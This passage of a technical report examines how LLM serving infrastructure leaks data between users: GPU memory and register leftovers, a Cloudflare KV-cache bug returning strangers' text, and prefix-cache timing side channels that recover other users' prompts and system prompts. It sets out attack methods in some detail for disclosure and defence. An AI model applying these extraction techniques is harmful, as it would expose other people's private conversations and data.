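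50,257 × 1,024 = 51,463,168

different vectors. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate them in advance. The researchers built a lookup table that lists, for each number, the token and position it came from. When 16 neighbouring leaked numbers all fitted the same vector, they had identified a token and its place in the text. Each new token of an answer goes through this step too, so the attack can reveal both the prompt and the answer.

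Pustelnik and colleagues report recovering every token correctly, but don't say how many texts they tried. Preparing the table for the first 30 positions took eight minutes on a desktop computer, and identifying each token took 22.5 seconds. At that speed, a 500-token conversation would take about three hours to recover, and the attacker could do this after the victim had left.

Perfect accuracy might be harder with long texts. A table for all 1,024 positions would have to cover about 40 billion numbers, but a 32-bit number has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so many entries would collide. An attacker could avoid most collisions by looking up several numbers together. Models such as Llama don't add a position vector at this step, so the table would need only one entry for each token's vector, which makes the search much easier.

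Two cooperating programs, one leaving data in registers and the other collecting it, transferred up to 413 megabits per second on Apple's GPU, 241 on NVIDIA's and 19 on Qualcomm's. These rates are upper limits for stealing from one program, because a real victim doesn't arrange its data for the attacker. The researchers captured up to 44.4% of one output from the first layer of a small image-recognition network that ran only once. They also reconstructed parts of other programs' windows in greyscale, using a jigsaw-solving algorithm to order the leaked tiles.

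### The earlier Intel flaw

Intel's integrated GPUs had the same kind of problem several years earlier. *iGPU Leak* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found that they didn't reset local memory or registers when switching between programs. The researchers could tell which website someone was visiting and could recover text, or the key, from a program that used the GPU for encryption.

Intel (2020) rated the flaw as medium severity, 6.3 out of 10. It affected most Core processors from the third to the tenth generation. The fifth generation was unaffected because its Linux driver already cleared the compute units at every switch to work around a different problem. This protection was accidental, like that of error-correcting memory on some NVIDIA cards. According to the Linux kernel's *drm/i915/gen9* patch, the developers copied that driver code unchanged for the GPUs in the sixth to tenth generations.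 The code uses a fast clearing command built into the hardware.

The third and fourth generations had no such command, so the driver had to run a small clearing program before restoring each program's state, according to *Security mitigation for Intel Gen7/7.5 HWs*, the developers' note on the patch. The technology site HEXUS reported tests by Phoronix in which an early version of the patch made a fourth-generation processor about 42% slower in graphics, but the final version, *drm/i915/gen7*, claims no loss of performance. The developers had probably improved it by then, but the clearing still reduced performance somewhat. A later change, *drm/i915*, calls the clearing "a relatively heavy hammer" and lets administrators switch it off.

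Ubuntu's first attempt at the Intel fix was incomplete in one of its older Linux versions. *i915 incomplete fix for CVE-2019-14615*, a page on Ubuntu's development site, Launchpad, describes a test for the repair in which a victim program and an attacking program run side by side for about a minute. If the attacker printed only zeros, the leak was considered fixed. This test would catch a constant leak but could easily miss one that depends on rare timing.

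Clearing on-chip memory at every switch also works only if the switch finishes normally. *Vulnerable Intel GPU Context* (2025) describes an attack on virtual machines that share one Intel GPU. Loading a program's saved state normally overwrites the previous program's values. The attacker stops the loading early, which leaves some of the old values visible. With administrator rights inside one virtual machine, the researchers used this to send data secretly between two virtual machines and to identify websites that someone was visiting in another. They tested only Intel GPUs, but restoring saved state may also help protect NVIDIA's on-chip memory, so a similar test there would be useful.

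### The state of the fixes

Trail of Bits reported LeftoverLocals in September 2023 to CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws. They had planned to publish on 11 December, but vendors asked for more time and the date moved to 16 January 2024. CERT/CC warns in its notice that an attacker could also read data from a kernel that is still running. Trail of Bits describes a listener that runs between kernels, so CERT/CC probably means that the victim's program is still active, not the individual kernel.

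Apple replied three days before publication and confirmed that its A17 and M3 chips contained fixes. In a test on 10 January, Trail of Bits found that the iPad Air no longer leaked, but the M2 MacBook Air still did. Qualcomm had released a firmware fix for some devices, and Imagination had included a fix in its December 2023 driver release. When Trail of Bits updated its account on 1 February 2024, it still listed the M2 as affected, and it was unclear whether other Qualcomm devices needed a fix.

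AMD took longer to release a fix. Tom's Hardware's *Graphics card flaw enables data theft in AMD, Apple, and Qualcomm chips* reported in January 2024 that AMD planned one for March, but AMD began releasing its optional isolation mode in May. In 2025, the server maker Eviden's *Vulnerability in AMD (GPU Kernel)* still gave customers the March 2024 plan. The Windows driver with the fix for the Radeon RX 7000 series, which includes the card in the chatbot experiment, came out in June 2025.

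AMD has also acknowledged the register flaw, although Pustelnik and colleagues hadn't tested any of its GPUs. AMD last revised its bulletin on the flaw in February 2026, adding fixed drivers for several laptop, desktop and embedded processors. For the Radeon RX 5000 and 6000 series Windows drivers, the bulletin still gives a target date of October 2025 and no exact version number. AMD may have released some of these drivers without updating the entry. Red Hat's tracking page for LeftoverLocals, *CVE-2023-4969 hw* (Keshri, 2023), may also be out of date, as it still had the status "NEW" when it was last changed in September 2025.

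Apple, NVIDIA and Qualcomm all reproduced the register leak and told Pustelnik and colleagues that they were working on fixes. The paper came out in January 2024, before any of those fixes had a version number, so an operator who shares NVIDIA GPUs between tenants should ask NVIDIA which driver or firmware release fixed the leak on each model. One remedy the paper proposes is for the GPU's firmware to clear registers before giving them to a new kernel, which would stop most of the attacks. Only the manufacturer can add this, because the GPU rejects firmware from anyone else. On Apple and Qualcomm GPUs, a kernel can protect itself by clearing its registers before it ends, but this doesn't work on NVIDIA GPUs.

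### How serious are these leaks for shared servers?

AMD and Red Hat both rate LeftoverLocals as medium severity. The risk is limited mainly because the attacker must run their own code on the same GPU while the victim is using it, which someone who only sends prompts to a hosted model can't do. A customer with a dedicated GPU shares it with no other tenant during the rental. When the rental ends, at most a few megabytes from the last kernels could remain.

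Trail of Bits accepts much of this. It considers large cloud companies such as AWS and Azure unlikely to let customers share a GPU, and thinks others might divide GPUs with technology that also separates local memory. But it couldn't see how these systems work internally, so it doesn't claim that they are safe. It also saw the leak on Linux servers with several users, including between Docker containers. Universities and companies often run such servers, where the attacker could be another user.

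Virtual machines may not prevent leaks either. Trail of Bits describes NVIDIA's vGPU as physically dividing the GPU, but virtual machines under vGPU can take turns on the same compute units. AMD issued separate fixes for leaks between virtual machines on two of its data-centre accelerators, which suggests that dividing the GPU had not been enough on those models.

Tenants also share GPUs through containers. Pustelnik and colleagues note that Google's Kubernetes service lets up to 48 tenants share one GPU. Those containers may all belong to one Google customer, but they could still be running work for different people, for example if that customer resells GPU access.

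The practical risk therefore depends mostly on how an operator shares its GPUs. A rating of medium seems fair for a typical laptop or a dedicated cloud server, but too low for a server where strangers run their own code on the same unpatched AMD GPU. The demonstrated attack lets one user follow another's private conversation almost word for word without special privileges.

### AMD's data-centre accelerators

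Trail of Bits tested only consumer AMD hardware, and no published experiment appears to have recovered a language model's text from AMD's Instinct data-centre accelerators. In CERT/CC's notice, Sorensen reasonably infers that machine learning in data centres may also be at risk, because most neural-network calculations use local memory heavily.

The stronger evidence comes from AMD itself. AMD lists these accelerators among the products that need a fix:

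| Accelerator | Fix for leaks between virtual machines | Fix for leaks within one machine |
|---|---|---|
| Instinct MI210 | Host driver 7.0.5 and new firmware, June 2025 | ROCm 6.3.1 |
| Instinct MI250 | Not applicable | ROCm 6.3.1 |
| Instinct MI300A | Not applicable | ROCm 6.2.4 |
| Instinct MI300X | Host driver, May 2024 | ROCm 6.2.4 |
| Radeon Instinct MI25; Radeon PRO V520, V620 and V710 | Contact AMD | Contact AMD |

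MI210 operators waited 13 months longer than MI300X operators for protection between virtual machines. Neither of AMD's two bulletins lists a data-centre accelerator newer than the MI300 series. AMD may have built the protection into later models, but it doesn't say so in either bulletin.

Installing the listed software isn't enough, because the isolation mode stays off until an administrator enables it. Phoronix's *AMD Implementing Process Isolation Support For Their GPU/Accelerator Driver* presumes that AMD developed the mode mainly for clouds where several users share Instinct accelerators. The slowdown it causes also hurts those operators most. A tenant on a shared accelerator should ask the provider which driver version it uses and whether the mode is on.

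## Can another customer's text appear in a model's answer?

A customer who can do nothing but send prompts will see another customer's text only if the server reads the wrong memory and the model turns the contents into words. This happened in 155 answers at Cloudflare in August and September 2026.

### Why servers overwrite KV pages instead of clearing them

Model servers normally reuse KV pages without erasing them, and KIberblick gives speed as the reason. An H100 can write a little over 3 TB per second to its global memory. At that rate, zeroing the 131 MB that Llama-3-8B needs for a 1,000-token prompt would take only about 40 microseconds. But a request's pages may be scattered across memory, and the server would have to finish clearing each one before writing anything new to it. The extra writes would also compete with decode, which depends more on memory than on computing speed, according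 to Cloudflare's post about its own servers, *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models*. Developers have had little reason to accept even a small delay, because software that works correctly writes each token's keys and values before any kernel reads them, whether or not the page was cleared.

That guarantee depends on the server correctly tracking where each request's tokens are stored and how many there are. For each request, it keeps an ordered list of pages and a length, which is the number of tokens stored in them. The attention kernel reads every position up to that length. If the server has stored 1,000 tokens but recorded a length of 2,000, the kernel will also read 1,000 positions of whatever earlier requests left behind. No error occurs, because the memory belongs to the server's own process and every address is valid.

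### Why old pages can produce fluent text

Because of how attention works, a language model that reads the wrong memory may write a fluent answer to someone else's question. Other programs usually crash or print nonsense when this happens.

For each new token, an attention layer calculates a query *q*. It compares the query with the key *k* at every stored position and takes a weighted average of the values *v*:

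output = Σ wᵢ vᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / √d).

Here *d* is the length of a key. The weights always add up to 1, however many entries are old, and the formula does not depend on which customer an entry came from. If the same model produced the old entries, they have the same format as new ones.

After prefill, the model works from the stored keys and values, not the text of the prompt. If those keys and values came from another customer's prompt, the model will continue that prompt instead.

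Even a few old cache pages can reveal a lot. Each layer mixes information between positions, so above the first layer, a token's key and value also reflect the tokens before it. A cache page from the middle of a contract could therefore carry some trace of the names near the start, even if another request has already overwritten the cache page for that part.

Tokens on an old page can also keep their original order, because Llama and many other models rotate each key by an angle that depends on the token's position and store the rotated key. Mixing pages from several prompts can confuse that order, because two or three tokens may all appear to be in the tenth position. The likely results range from a coherent answer about one old prompt to a blend of several prompts or nonsense.

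### How the Cloudflare leak worked

Workers AI is Cloudflare's service for running open models on its own GPUs. On 27 August 2026 it added GLM-5.3, a coding model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model's context window, the longest text it can take into account at once, is 1,048,576 tokens.

Cloudflare used the SGLang server to run prefill and decode on separate groups of GPUs. After prefill, it sent the KV cache to a decode machine by remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card writes straight into another machine's memory.

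The pool of KV pages on the prefill GPUs could hold only 681,280 tokens, about 65% of the advertised window. Large models leave little memory to spare. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer*, a post about serving GLM and another large model, describes storing KV entries with fewer bits and compressing the weights to make everything fit. According to KIberblick, Cloudflare knew about the shortfall before launch but expected SGLang to reject longer prompts with an error.

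Cloudflare had been more cautious with the previous version, announcing a window of 262,144 tokens in June although that model also supported 1,048,576 (*Introducing GLM-5.2 on Workers AI*, 2026). If GLM-5.3 had had the same limit, no accepted prompt would have come near the size of the pool.

SGLang did refuse the longer prompts, but the refusal failed to stop them. The accounts in Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026), which quotes the company's post-mortem at length, and in KIberblick together give this sequence:

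1. A customer sends a prompt longer than 681,280 tokens but within the advertised window.
2. SGLang marks the request as rejected and replaces the prompt with a placeholder of one token.
3. A later check asks whether the request has finished, but not whether SGLang has rejected it. The request carries on.
4. The prefill machine processes the placeholder and writes a single KV page.
5. The decode machine reads all the pages reserved for the original prompt. Except for that one page, they still hold data from earlier requests.
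6. The model generates an answer, and the customer receives it with HTTP status 200, the web's code for success.

Suppose the prompt has 700,000 tokens and each page holds 64. The request then needs

700,000 / 64 = 10,937.5, so 10,938 pages.

Prefill writes one of the pages, which leaves 10,937 pages of old data. The page size of 64 is an assumption, but it fits the pool size of 681,280, which is a multiple of 64 (10,645 × 64) but not of 128.

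The one fresh page doesn't help the customer either, because it contains the placeholder and none of the prompt, which the model never received. If all 700,000 positions got equal attention, the placeholder would have a weight of 1 in 700,000, and other customers' data would have nearly all the rest. If the earlier requests averaged 20,000 tokens, those positions could hold leftover data from 35 of them.

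The failure required two machines with different records of the prompt's length. The prefill side was processing one token, while the decode side's record still showed hundreds of thousands. On a single server, both stages would normally use the same record, so the placeholder would have shortened the request for both. This is probably why the SGLang team, as KIberblick reports, considers a single server without this kind of transfer unaffected.

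### Discovery and repair

Gadi Evron, a researcher at the security company Knostic, reported the leak through Cloudflare's bug bounty programme. The times below are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 July | An SGLang user reports a related fault to the project |
| 27 August | Cloudflare launches GLM-5.3 with the undersized pool |
| 8 September, late | Evron's report arrives |
| 9 September | Cloudflare declares an incident and reproduces the leak within 25 minutes |
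| 9 September, 14:00 | Cloudflare makes the model private |
| 9 September, 19:40 | The model is public again, with a corrected pool and a patched server |
| 19 October | SGLang releases version 0.5.22 |
| 26 October | Cloudflare and the SGLang team publish their accounts |

If the fault occurs whenever a prompt is too long, a paired-job test needs only an over-long second prompt to trigger it, which would be consistent with how quickly the fault was reproduced.

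Even Cloudflare's status-code checks could have caught the leak before launch, because requests that triggered it returned a success code where the company expected an error. A single 700,000-token prompt would have shown the mismatch, even if nobody had read the answer. Evidently, either the checks never included such a prompt or nobody compared the result with the expected error.

The model stayed public for at least 14 hours after Evron's report. IsDown's *Cloudflare Workers AI increased errors* (2026), an outage-tracking site's copy of Cloudflare's status notice, classes the incident as minor and mentions only errors when using GLM-5.3. It puts the duration at about 5.8 hours, close to the five hours and 40 minutes for which the model was private. The notice that customers saw on 9 September therefore seems to describe the shutdown and not the leak that caused it.

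Cloudflare published its full account 47 days after the repair. Publishing earlier could have shown attackers where to look, because other companies were running the same software and SGLang's fixes came out only in October. But Cloudflare could have warned affected customers privately during those weeks, and neither Digital Matters nor KIberblick found any statement in the post-mortem that it did.

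To fix the problem, Cloudflare enlarged the prefill pool to about 2.04 million tokens, three times its old size and nearly twice the context window, so any prompt that fits the window now fits the pool. Two prompts of the maximum length would still slightly exceed the pool, so one might have to wait. The larger pool protects only this model on Cloudflare's machines, but the patched SGLang also rejects an over-long request before any data moves between machines, which protects operators who make the same configuration mistake.

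Cloudflare also added a check before each launch that compares the size of the pool with the context length. KIberblick advises other SGLang operators to repeat this comparison after any change to the weights, their numerical precision or the way the model is split across GPUs. Each of these alters the amount of memory left for the cache, so a pool that was large enough before the change may be too small afterward.

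*Announcing SGLang v1.0* (2026), from LMSYS, the organisation behind SGLang, presents the 4 December release as the start of a series with clearer compatibility rules. According to *SGLang v1.0.0 공개* (2026), a summary on a Korean developer forum, the new version rejects some settings that the 0.5 series only warned about, adjusted or ignored, either by refusing to start or by returning an error to the user. An undersized pool may not be among those settings, which operators can check by sending a prompt that is too long.

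### A leak that looked like garbage

The July report on SGLang's public issue tracker was titled "aborted prefill requests cause decode to generate garbage". KIberblick identifies the bug it describes as the one that later exposed data at Cloudflare. The report was public for more than seven weeks before GLM-5.3 launched, but the user who found the bug had described broken output rather than a breach of privacy.

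That reading was understandable, because someone testing a server with no other users will find only their own earlier prompts in the old pages, and mixed-up fragments of test prompts don't look like stolen data. On a freshly started server, many pages may never have held a prompt. If they contain zeros, the model gives weight to thousands of empty entries, and its answer is likely to become incoherent.

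On a busy public service, the same pages are full of other people's recent work. The same fault could therefore give a developer nonsense in testing and later give a customer a stranger's text, without any change in the code. A developer who gets garbage after a cancelled or rejected request should find out where it came from before treating it as a quality problem. An easy way to do that would be to repeat the test with a canary in an earlier request.

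### Late writes into another request's pages

The SGLang team's post of 26 October, which KIberblick summarises, also covered the related faults with cancelled requests, in which old data arrives late and overwrites a new request's correct data. At Cloudflare, the decode machine instead read old data that had not been overwritten.

Suppose Alice sends a long prompt and then closes the connection. The decode machine cancels her request, frees its memory pages and reassigns them to Bob. But the prefill machine is still sending Alice's keys and values, and its network card keeps writing them to the addresses it received at the start, which now belong to Bob. The model then reads some of Alice's keys and values when it generates Bob's answer.

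The SGLang team calls this a "distributed use-after-free". In an ordinary use-after-free, a program keeps using memory it has already given back. Here, one machine gives the memory back and another keeps using it. RDMA makes the mistake easier to miss because the write doesn't involve the receiving machine's processor, so no software there can check it.

The more data there is to transfer, the longer such a collision is possible. DeepSeek-V2's compressed cache takes 69,120 bytes per token, so a prompt of 100,000 tokens produces about 6.9 GB, which takes at least 0.14 seconds to send over a 400-gigabit-per-second network link. The transfer may last longer, since a server can send the first parts of the cache while it is still computing the rest. On a service with thousands of users, some will cancel a request during a transfer.

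Bob might not notice the problem. In the Cloudflare case, the customer's whole prompt was missing, so the answer was unrelated to the question. But a late write may replace only a few of Bob's pages. He could then get a mostly sensible answer with an unfamiliar name in it, and mistake the name for an ordinary hallucination.

Clearing pages between requests would have helped at Cloudflare, because the decode machine would have read zeros. It wouldn't reliably protect against late writes, because Alice's data can arrive after the pages are cleared. To prevent that, the decode machine can't reuse her pages until it has confirmed that the transfer has stopped. SGLang also offers a checksum, off by default, that lets the decode machine check that it received the right data.

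The faults affected default configurations from the 0.4 series onward. That series dates from early 2025, so the affected configurations were in use for well over a year. The faults concern installations that separate prefill from decode and use Mooncake, NIXL or MORI to transfer the cache. Version 0.5.21 protects Mooncake and NIXL by default, and MORI needs 0.5.22. Some further corrections were due only in 0.5.23. The developers didn't add the fixes to older series. They described temporary settings for operators who couldn't immediately upgrade from 0.5.19 or 0.5.20, but warned that these don't replace an update.

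There is no public count of how many answers late writes may have contaminated at other companies. Such a count would be hard to produce because a collision depends on timing and may leave no sign in the logs.

### What the figure of 155 can show

Cloudflare's count is probably reliable for the fault it describes. Only prompts too long for the pool triggered that fault, and providers normally record prompt lengths for billing, so Cloudflare could have found the affected requests without storing their text.

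But the number counts answers, not the customers whose data leaked. In the example above, one answer had access to the remains of 35 earlier requests. If that were typical, 155 answers could have drawn on as many as

155 × 35 = 5,425

requests. The model would have repeated only a small part of that material, and some old pages would have served several answers, so the number of people whose words actually appeared must have been lower. It could still have been well above 155. Identifying them would require a record of which pages each request had used, or a comparison of the leaked answers with earlier prompts.

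The 155 affected answers probably went to far fewer than 155 customers. Digital Matters reports that a small number of customers received them. The way coding agents work could explain this. According to Cloudflare's post on large models, an agent resends the entire conversation with every new request, including all earlier prompts, answers and code. Once a conversation had passed 681,280 tokens, every further turn would have set off the bug again, so a handful of long sessions could account for all 155 answers.

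An agent normally adds each answer to the conversation, so another customer's leaked text could have ended up in the recipient's saved history and logs. Repairing the server wouldn't have removed those copies. An agent may also edit files or run commands based on an answer, so one that received an answer meant for a different project could have made changes nobody asked for, although there are no reports that this happened.

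Baba Aissa (2026), in *Chez Cloudflare, un modèle d’IA a renvoyé à certains clients le contenu*, an article for the French technology site Numerama, stresses that the recipients saw no error message. Some may have mistaken the odd answers for ordinary model errors, especially since very long prompts often lead to poor answers anyway.

Cloudflare writes that it "found no evidence of deliberate exploitation" and that the affected requests looked like ordinary work with long contexts. This is believable because few people knew about the bug, 155 requests in two weeks is not many for someone collecting data, and an attacker couldn't have chosen whose text to receive.

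Still, a deliberate attack would have looked much the same in the logs, because it required only a very long prompt and no unusual commands. Cloudflare charges $1.40 per million input tokens for GLM-5.3, so each attempt would have cost about a dollar at list price. An investigator might find suspicious signs, such as meaningless padding in the prompts or an account that sent a series of huge, unrelated prompts. Without such signs, the company can fairly say that it found nothing, but it can't rule out that one of the 155 requests came from someone who knew what it would do.

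Cloudflare also says that no other model on Workers AI was affected. It could confirm this for the over-length fault by comparing each model's pool with its context window. Late writes don't depend on prompt length, so neither that comparison nor the figure of 155 shows whether any occurred.

### A related fault in vLLM

vLLM had a flaw that could also make a model answer from the wrong pages, though the server would have chosen those pages on purpose. To find saved pages for a prompt it has seen before, vLLM calculates a hash, a short number that stands for a piece of text. Different texts should practically never have the same hash. Early versions used the hash function built into the Python programming language, and a change in Python 3.12 made its results more predictable.

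The project's developers disclosed the problem in February 2025 as CVE-2025-25183. An attacker who knew which prompts were in use could try to construct a different prompt with the same hash and send it first. The server would then reuse the attacker's pages for the victim's request. The developers rated the severity as low and fixed the flaw in version 0.7.2 by starting the hash calculation from a less predictable value. The advisory doesn't report that anyone had carried out the attack.

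The more likely harm was interference, with the victim's answer coming partly from the attacker's text. A collision could in principle also give someone an answer based on a stranger's saved prompt. Scrubbing freed memory would prevent neither, because the pages were cached deliberately and the mistake was matching them to the wrong request.

NIXL and Mooncake also work with model servers other than SGLang. Those servers don't necessarily have the same faults, because the errors were in how SGLang tracked requests and pages. But any server that separates prefill from decode has to handle a cancellation on two machines, and its developers should test what happens when one machine receives the cancellation late.

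### Mix-ups outside the GPU

A user who sees a stranger's text can't tell which part of the service failed. In some well-known cases, the failure didn't involve the GPU.

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after some users saw titles from other people's chat histories. The company traced the fault to redis-py, a library its web servers used to fetch user information from a database called Redis. The servers shared a set of connections to the database. Each connection worked like a pair of queues, with requests going in and replies coming out in the same order. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply stayed in the queue. The next request on that connection could then receive that reply, even if the request came from a different user.

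The leftover reply usually had the wrong form and caused an error, but when it had the expected form, the web server accepted it as genuine. OpenAI had made a change that morning which greatly increased cancelled requests, and so mix-ups. The same fault may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. The details included names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, but not full card numbers.

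This leak closely resembles SGLang's late writes. In both, one side abandoned a request while the other was still answering it, and the answer went to the next request. But the chat titles and payment details came from a database and were not generated by the model from anyone's KV cache, so clearing GPU memory would not have prevented the leak.

A web cache can cause similar trouble. It keeps copies of pages so that the main server doesn't have to regenerate them for each visitor, which is safe only if the pages are the same for everyone. Also in March 2023, the security researcher Gal Nagli showed that the cache in front of ChatGPT could store a page containing a user's private login data as if it were a public file. An attacker who persuaded a user to open a prepared link could collect the copy and take over the account. OpenAI fixed the problem soon after Nagli reported it.

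Other incidents are harder to classify. The web security company cside describes a disruption at Anthropic that affected several Claude models, including Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6. Some users reported API answers that had nothing to do with their prompts. In one widely shared case, a person's task seemed to appear in an unrelated user's answer. Anthropic labelled the incident "elevated errors" and has not confirmed that data passed between customers.

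Cloudflare's notice used almost the same label for a real leak, but providers also use such wording for all kinds of ordinary failures, so the label alone can't show whether data leaked. An answer can also be irrelevant without containing anyone's data. In August 2025, a configuration error on some of Anthropic's servers made Claude insert Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. The company's report attributed this to a fault in how the servers chose tokens. A user who saw only the strange text might easily have suspected a leak.

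The provider is in the best position to tell these cases apart. If it keeps answers, it can search other customers' answers for the reported text. A long exact match would suggest that the model answered correctly and the surrounding software sent the answer to the wrong person. A fault in the KV cache leads the model to write a new answer, so there will usually be no exact match, but the names and details in it should appear in someone else's recent prompt. If they appear nowhere in the provider's records, the model may have invented them.

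## What do saved caches and host memory reveal to a later user?

A prefix cache can leak even when it works as its developers intended, unlike the leaks between requests described so far, which all began with a fault. A later user can tell from a fast answer that someone else has sent the same opening text. Servers also leave prompts in host memory, log files and saved conversations, but reading those usually requires more access than permission to send prompts.

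### How response times reveal a cached prompt

vLLM and SGLang both have prefix caching on by default, according to Wu, Ying and colleagues, in *Cache Me, Catch You*. vLLM divides a prompt into blocks of 16 tokens and labels each block with a hash of its own tokens and the previous block's hash:

h₀ = H(tokens 1–16), h₁ = H(h₀, tokens 17–32), and so on.

Two prompts share a block only if all their tokens are identical up to the end of that block. The server reuses the longest matching run of blocks and computes the rest during prefill.

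Caching shortens the *time to first token*, the delay between sending a prompt and receiving the first token of the answer. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, measured this delay for Qwen2.5-7B on an A100. With a shared beginning of 2,119 tokens, the delay was 149.6 milliseconds when the text was new and 32.8 milliseconds when it was cached.

Suppose an attacker suspects that another customer has been working on a particular contract. They send the contract's opening pages and ask for a one-token answer. If the answer comes back unusually fast, somebody has probably sent that text recently. The test doesn't reveal who sent it, and the attacker must already have the text.

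The attack is also hard to repeat. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that the attacker's own request puts the text in the cache, so a second fast answer doesn't show that another user sent it. The attacker has to wait for the entry to expire before trying again. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists cache lifetimes of five minutes for Anthropic, an hour by default for Google's Gemini, and hours to days for DeepSeek.

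Pennas and colleagues found that heavy traffic makes the time difference between cached and uncached prompts harder to detect, and that faster GPUs shrink it because they process uncached text more quickly. In tests on commercial services, Gu and colleagues could distinguish cached prompts fairly consistently above about 1,000 tokens, but did no better than chance as the length approached zero.

### From checking a guess to recovering a prompt

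An attacker who knows how a prompt begins can try to recover the rest one piece at a time. *Mirage* (2026) describes a method in which the attacker sends the known beginning followed by a guess at the next piece. If the response arrives faster than it does for other guesses, the guess was right, and the attacker adds it to the known beginning.

Whether this is practical depends on how much text the attacker must guess at each step. Addagada's example uses a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens. If the cache can match a single extra token, finding the next one takes at most 152,000 guesses, and far fewer if the attacker tries likely words first. With 16-token blocks, nothing speeds up until all 16 tokens are right, and there are

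152,000¹⁶ ≈ 10⁸³

possibilities. vLLM 0.26 no longer allows one-token blocks, which Addagada considers enough to make the reconstruction of free text infeasible there.

Researchers had demonstrated prompt reconstruction on servers with finer matching. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) targeted the hidden system prompt of a chatbot running on SGLang, with the attacker connecting over a local network. In *I Know What You Asked*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recovered other users' prompts from a different signal, the order in which answers came back. Their attack, PromptPeek, relied on a scheduling rule that first serves the request with the longest cached beginning, so the order showed which guess had matched.

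Chu and colleagues summarise PromptPeek's results as 95% success on whole prompts, at 148 to 306 requests per token. For the earlier attack, they give a success rate of 89% and about 113 requests. At 200 requests per token, a 100-token prompt would take 20,000 requests.

Gu and colleagues doubt that the 2024 attack threatened real services. The attack ran without internet delays, used knowledge of which prompts were likely, and cleared the cache between measurements, which an outside customer can't do. When they tried extraction on commercial services, they couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token. A single wrong token also ruins every later guess, because the beginning of the guessed prompt no longer matches the cached one.

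Prompts built from a template are easier targets. Addagada describes a bank's assistant whose prompts differ only in an account number and a month. An eight-digit account number has 100 million possible values, or between 10,000 and a million once the attacker knows the digits that identify the branch. At one guess per second, 10,000 guesses take under three hours, but 100 million take more than three years, far longer than a cache would keep the entry. Checking whether one particular account number is in the cache takes a single request, however large the blocks are. An attack called InputSnatch used this approach on medical prompts under realistic limits on time and requests, and recovered 62% of the diseases but only 13.5% of the symptom descriptions.

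Some applications also use a *semantic cache*, which stores finished answers and returns one when a new question has a similar meaning. A later user can therefore receive an answer the model wrote for someone else, including any personal details in it, without knowing the exact wording of the original question. InputSnatch extracted between 43% and 100% of its targets from such caches across 13 legal subjects.

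### Tests of commercial services

Gu and colleagues audited 17 providers in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, each one token long. Another account then sent a prompt that matched the first 95% but ended differently. The researchers compared 250 response times for these matching prompts with 250 for entirely new prompts, and counted a difference only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests.

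Tests detected caching at eight providers. At seven of them (Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate), unrelated customers shared a cache. At OpenAI and Azure, this sharing affected only an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers for search. OpenAI's chat model shared its cache only within an organisation, as OpenAI's documentation stated.

Average precision measured how well response times separated cached prompts from new ones. With equal numbers of each, guessing gives about 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Most results were near 0.8, with a low of about 0.7 at Lepton and a high of 1.00 at Replicate. At most providers, the victim had to send the prompt only once for detection. The two embedding services needed 25 copies, probably because they spread requests over several servers with separate caches.

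At least five providers made changes after the researchers reported the results. A provider where the audit found nothing may still have had a cache. For example, the researchers found no difference in DeepSeek's timing, but its responses showed that it was reusing cached tokens and keeping each user's cache separate.

A year later, isolation between accounts had improved, but reselling access to the providers could undo it. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks between November and December 2025, with 250 pairs of requests for each arrangement. Separate accounts that used the providers directly didn't share a cache. Fahey then sent the same kinds of requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes its customers' prompts to many providers. OpenRouter logs in with its own credentials by default, so a provider sees all OpenRouter customers as one organisation.

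Through OpenRouter, one user's prompt could match another's cached prompt at all three providers. Groq's responses include the number of cached tokens, which showed a match every time without the attacker having to time anything. At Fireworks, the attacker could detect sharing from the average delay, which was 386 milliseconds for cached prompts and 428 for new ones. At OpenAI, only 12 of 250 requests (4.8%) matched, far below the 50% that Fahey had required to count this kind of evidence as positive. Those matches still probably reflect real sharing, because two random prompts would almost never agree on 3,891 tokens by accident.

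The sharing stopped when users supplied their own provider credentials through OpenRouter. Fahey reported the problem to OpenRouter, which acknowledged it and asked to see the code, but did not reply after receiving an invitation. A reseller's customers therefore can't rely on the provider's promise to separate accounts unless the reseller also separates its customers from one another.

### Reading the cache through other requests

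Sun and Xiao showed in November 2026 that a provider can't hide a cache hit by delaying the fast answer, because the hit also shortens the wait for every request queued behind it.

Model servers process tokens in steps, each with a fixed token limit. On the L40S GPU used in most of the tests, vLLM's default limit was 2,048. A prompt whose beginning is cached uses less of that limit, so the requests behind it can be processed sooner. To detect this, the attacker sends short requests before and after the test prompt and counts how many steps the server needs to finish them. On an idle server, four requests were enough. A request behind the test prompt received its first token after about 153 milliseconds if the text was cached and just over 300 if it wasn't.

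The researchers then simulated other customers' requests by replaying recorded traffic from Microsoft's Azure. At up to half of the server's capacity, a single test detected whether a text of 256, 1,024 or 4,096 tokens was cached with an advantage (the rate of correct "cached" answers minus the rate of false ones) of at least 0.98. Each test took between 176 requests for the shortest texts and 20 for the longest. Under the same load, using the test prompt's own response time instead gave an advantage of at most 0.19 for a 1,024-token text.

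In a more realistic test, a victim asked questions of a system that looks up passages in 48 Wikipedia articles and adds them to the prompt. The attacker knew when the victim had asked and had to choose among four candidate passages. The attacker picked the right one 97% of the time on an idle server and 85% of the time at half capacity, compared with 25% for random guessing.

The attack is harder with a long list of candidate texts because false alarms add up. The observed false-alarm rate was one in 782, but the data are consistent with a rate as high as 0.61%. At that rate, an attacker who tests 1,000 texts, only one of which is cached, would get about six false alarms. The attack is also harder when several servers keep separate caches. When a router sent requests to four servers in rotation, a single test for a 1,024-token text had an advantage of 0.11 or less. Testing every server raised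 the advantage to between 0.34 and 0.41.

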